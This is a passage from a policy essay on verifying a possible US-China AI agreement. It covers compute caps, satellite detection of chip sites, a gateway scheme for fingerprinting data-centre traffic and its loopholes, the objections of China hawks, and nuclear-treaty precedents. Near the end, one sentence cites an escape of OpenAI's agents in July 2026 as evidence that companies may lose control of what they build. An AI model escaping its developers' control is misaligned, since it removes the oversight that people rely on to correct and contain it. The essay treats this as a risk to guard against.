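| 10,000 | Cooling towers on an unusually small building | 2 days | 6 years |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 23 days | 63 years |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 8 months | 630 years |

Satellites can find most sites of 10,000 chips or more if the owners don't try to hide them. That estimate rests on a single public study, and intelligence agencies may do better. It is enough to show that supporters could defend the looser cap far more easily than the stricter one against the charge that a rival would cheat.

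The looser cap would not stay adequate for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁷ operations today would need only 10²⁴ in a little over six years, and the cap would have to fall with it. Their draft therefore also bans some research. To enforce the ban, it relies on interviews and whistleblowers among the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do such work. The research ban is the part of the plan most open to the charge that a rival would cheat, and it becomes harder to enforce as AI does more of the research and fewer people need to know about it.

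### Checking a known data centre

Governments would also need to check the data centres they know about. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a way to do this without exposing the owner's secrets:

1. Inspectors make sure that every cable between the data centre and the outside world passes through a gateway device.
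2. The gateway overwrites the spare fields in each packet of data with random numbers that the two countries generate together, and it sends packets on a fixed schedule. This removes places where the owner could hide a message.
3. The gateway computes a fingerprint of the data, a short code that changes if the data change, and sends only the fingerprints to the other country. The owner receives a copy of the same signal and can confirm that nothing else got out.
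4. The owner stores the data. Later the other country picks fingerprints at random, and the owner has to supply the matching data to a secure facility. The facility reruns the computation and checks it against the rules without showing the data to the other country.

Sampling makes this practical. If an owner misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of catching at least one false record, however much data the site handled.

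Cankaya and colleagues admit several gaps. Nobody has yet built and tested the gateway. AI models do not give exactly the same output each time, and an owner could hide information in the small differences. In the worst case, the owner of a site with 200,000 chips could smuggle out a large model this way in under three days. Radio signals or power lines might also carry data out. The method does not cover sites the other country has not found.

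In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues propose combining six kinds of evidence: security features inside chips, devices like the gateway, power sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. A cheater would have to defeat all six. They believe governments could eventually be confident in such a system, but expect determined cheaters to get around the technical parts until researchers solve a long list of problems.

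Inspectors could start sooner with cruder methods. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access to data centres can often make up for missing technology. As a last resort, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), countries could switch their chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. That would be expensive because the same chips serve paying customers, whereas a government lost no revenue by scrapping a missile.

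### Who could vouch for an agreement

The experts who reassured senators about nuclear treaties were mostly generals and former officials. In AI, many of the best-informed people work for companies the rules would cover, so critics can dismiss their support as self-interest, as David Sacks did in 2026. The nearest precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which chemical companies had a reason to support because exporters in countries that stayed out would lose sales.

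AI companies could have a commercial reason to support inspections. Baker and colleagues suggest that if inspectors could verify how foreign buyers used American chips, Washington could replace some blanket export bans with rules on use, and chipmakers would earn more. Nvidia, which has campaigned against the bans, would then have an interest in inspections.

Support from companies can't replace support from hawks, but a few hawks have left room for an agreement. When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance in 2025 about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he did not know, because China might not pause as well. A pause that both sides could verify would address that concern. An article in Townhall (2026), a conservative outlet, conceded that Chinese companies "cheat, distill U.S. models, and steal AI chips" but still favoured what it called a competitive floor, under which the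 two countries would cooperate against dangers that neither could handle alone. It argued that an AI threat from a company in either country endangers both.

Even a hawk willing to support an agreement would need evidence that the rival will comply, and at present nobody could rule out a secret Chinese training run. A Chinese general could not rule out a secret American one either.

### What hawks could get in return

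Some of the safeguards that the Joint Chiefs obtained in 1963 would transfer easily to an AI agreement. The government could promise to fund its own AI laboratories, improve its monitoring of China and stay ready to resume training. Staying ready would cost little, because the chips would still exist. But China's chips would still exist too, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country abandoning their agreement might need little time to build a dangerous system.

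Earlier presidents offered hawks weapons that the treaty did not limit, such as the Trident submarine and the MX missile, in return for their support. That is harder with AI because military and civilian users rely on the same general-purpose models, so a cap on the most capable ones would limit the armed forces as well. The concessions would have to involve something else, perhaps cyber defence or drones that run on small models. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) outlines a possible package, though not as part of a treaty. The United States would strengthen its economy and armed forces with AI, keep dangerous systems from rogue groups, and deter any country from a destabilising project by threatening sabotage.

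Many China hawks would ask first for tighter chip controls, which Dario Amodei included in his September plan. Moscow does not seem to have minded the extra defence spending that Carter and Obama offered to win support at home, but Beijing strongly objects to chip controls. Offering them to win support in Washington could make China less willing to agree.

### Steps without a treaty

Matching promises by the United States and China would not need a Senate vote. One example is the AI safety channel the two governments agreed on in September, which Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported alongside a pledge to keep working on tariff cuts.

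Experts had expected about that much. On 14 September the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published two assessments. *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) weighed the companies' new commitments against the state of the technology and the danger to people. *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) advised readers not to count the two leaders out either, since fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of their agenda. Campbell's *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* (2026) also considered a sweeping slowdown unlikely but saw an opening on the most dangerous risks. After the summit, Prescott's *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* (2026) warned that people might remember it as a "fatal blunder". The channel could still be the first of several steps, however.

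The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 shows the risk in such promises, since Moscow prepared new tests while still negotiating. A company's preparations for a training run could be even harder to detect, and with the American lead at about seven months, a few months of undetected work would matter a great deal.

Informal promises are quicker to make than treaties. Treaties that reached the Senate often took most of a year to get a vote, and *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer 2026) observes that most institutions, including governments, cannot keep up with AI. The two countries could promise to observe a limit for six months and renew it if the checks went well. A short term would also address the objection of Republicans who in 1999 accepted a voluntary halt to nuclear tests but not a permanent one. But supporters would have to win the argument again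 at every renewal, which Japan's treaty faction failed to do in the 1930s.

### Who should propose it

Nikolai Bulganin's praise for a test halt did not help Adlai Stevenson in 1956, and Chinese sponsorship would probably hurt an AI agreement in Washington. NIPP (2026) argued in July that rules proposed by China would disproportionately disadvantage the United States, because China takes the benefits of trade agreements and uses its power to escape their obligations. That concern is a fair reason to insist on inspection, but it applies to any agreement with China, whoever drafts it. A text from Britain, which plans to propose an AI compact at the G20 in 2027, would at least avoid the appearance that Beijing wrote it.

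China has its own terms for an agreement. Its 2025 action plan called for countries to cooperate on developing AI as well as regulating it, which is hard to reconcile with American chip controls. In a collection from Tsinghua University by Xiao, Sun and colleagues, Xiao Qian noted that discussion of Trump's visit to China had centred on tariffs, trade and semiconductors, and argued that cooperation on safety still matters. China also demands that American companies face the same safety and audit rules as Chinese ones, which Washington could accept without loosening its chip controls.

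### Salib's threat and other designs

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would put the United States and China in charge of a council that could change the caps. The agreement would begin with transparency measures and build up to the full ban. Scher and colleagues admit that it would give up the American lead and that neither government yet has the will to sign it. Two academics, Goldstein and Salib, proposed instead in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025) that both countries back the world's best laboratory together. Neither country would then have to fear the other's laboratory, but American critics could say, with some reason, that Washington was handing over its best technology.

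In October 2026, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib took a tougher line in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. They argue that China will never accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington should be ready to threaten to choke off the trade that China's AI industry depends on ("throttling") to win a deal that binds both countries. The plan also offers its advocates some protection against the loyalty charge, because it is hard to portray someone who threatens China as its dupe.

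A similar threat, NATO's 1979 decision to put new missiles in Europe unless talks succeeded, helped produce the INF Treaty, but only after eight years, and AI may not allow that much time. China can also retaliate. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* points out that China controls about 70 percent of the world's rare earth supply and that its exporters found ways around earlier American tariffs. Beijing may also doubt the threat. The Australian Financial Review's *The Trump-Xi Truce Shows Who Really Holds the Leverage* (2025) described American policy as lurching between confrontation and accommodation, and six weeks later Trump agreed to sell China a much better chip.

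A threat also works only if the other side believes the threat will end once it signs a deal. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could commit itself to using powerful AI within limits, such as respecting other countries' sovereignty. It warns that such commitments might help adversaries coerce the United States, so the commitments should cover only reasonable demands.

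### When keeping the lead is the better protection

Other analysts favor pressure on China but are skeptical of a deal. *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calls a campaign of "maximum pressure" to widen the American lead "the only responsible path". It argues that if Washington made a deal from a weaker position, it would have to hope that China complied and did not use its new capabilities against the United States.

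The case for keeping the lead is stronger for AI than it was for missiles. A few dozen hidden missiles would hardly have mattered when each side had thousands. If AI can rapidly improve itself, one hidden data centre might give its owner a lasting advantage, and a strict cap would increase the reward for cheating because everyone else would have stopped. On present evidence, nobody can rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. A country that is well ahead can also withstand a rival's cheating.

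For this to be a reason to refuse even a mutual, inspected agreement, the lead would also have to last, although Chinese companies have so far followed within months. An essay in Lawfare argues that AI will spread faster than earlier weapons did, so a country could make its lead permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research or threatening it with annihilation. Advocates of the lead would have to be willing to do one of these. China would also have to let the Americans get that far, though Hendrycks and colleagues think a rival could sabotage such a project fairly easily.

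American companies would also have to keep control of what they built quickly, and the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is a poor sign. The government would have to make sure the companies used the extra time for safety, but their September accord requires no delay.

The view also depends on verification remaining poor. If engineers could build and test a gateway like the one Cankaya and colleagues describe, and intelligence agencies could find smaller sites, refusing a mutual limit would be harder to justify. Those who want a deal and those who want to keep the American lead could both favour tighter chip controls now. They differ over whether the United States should ever relax those controls in exchange for a Chinese limit, which it has not yet offered to do.
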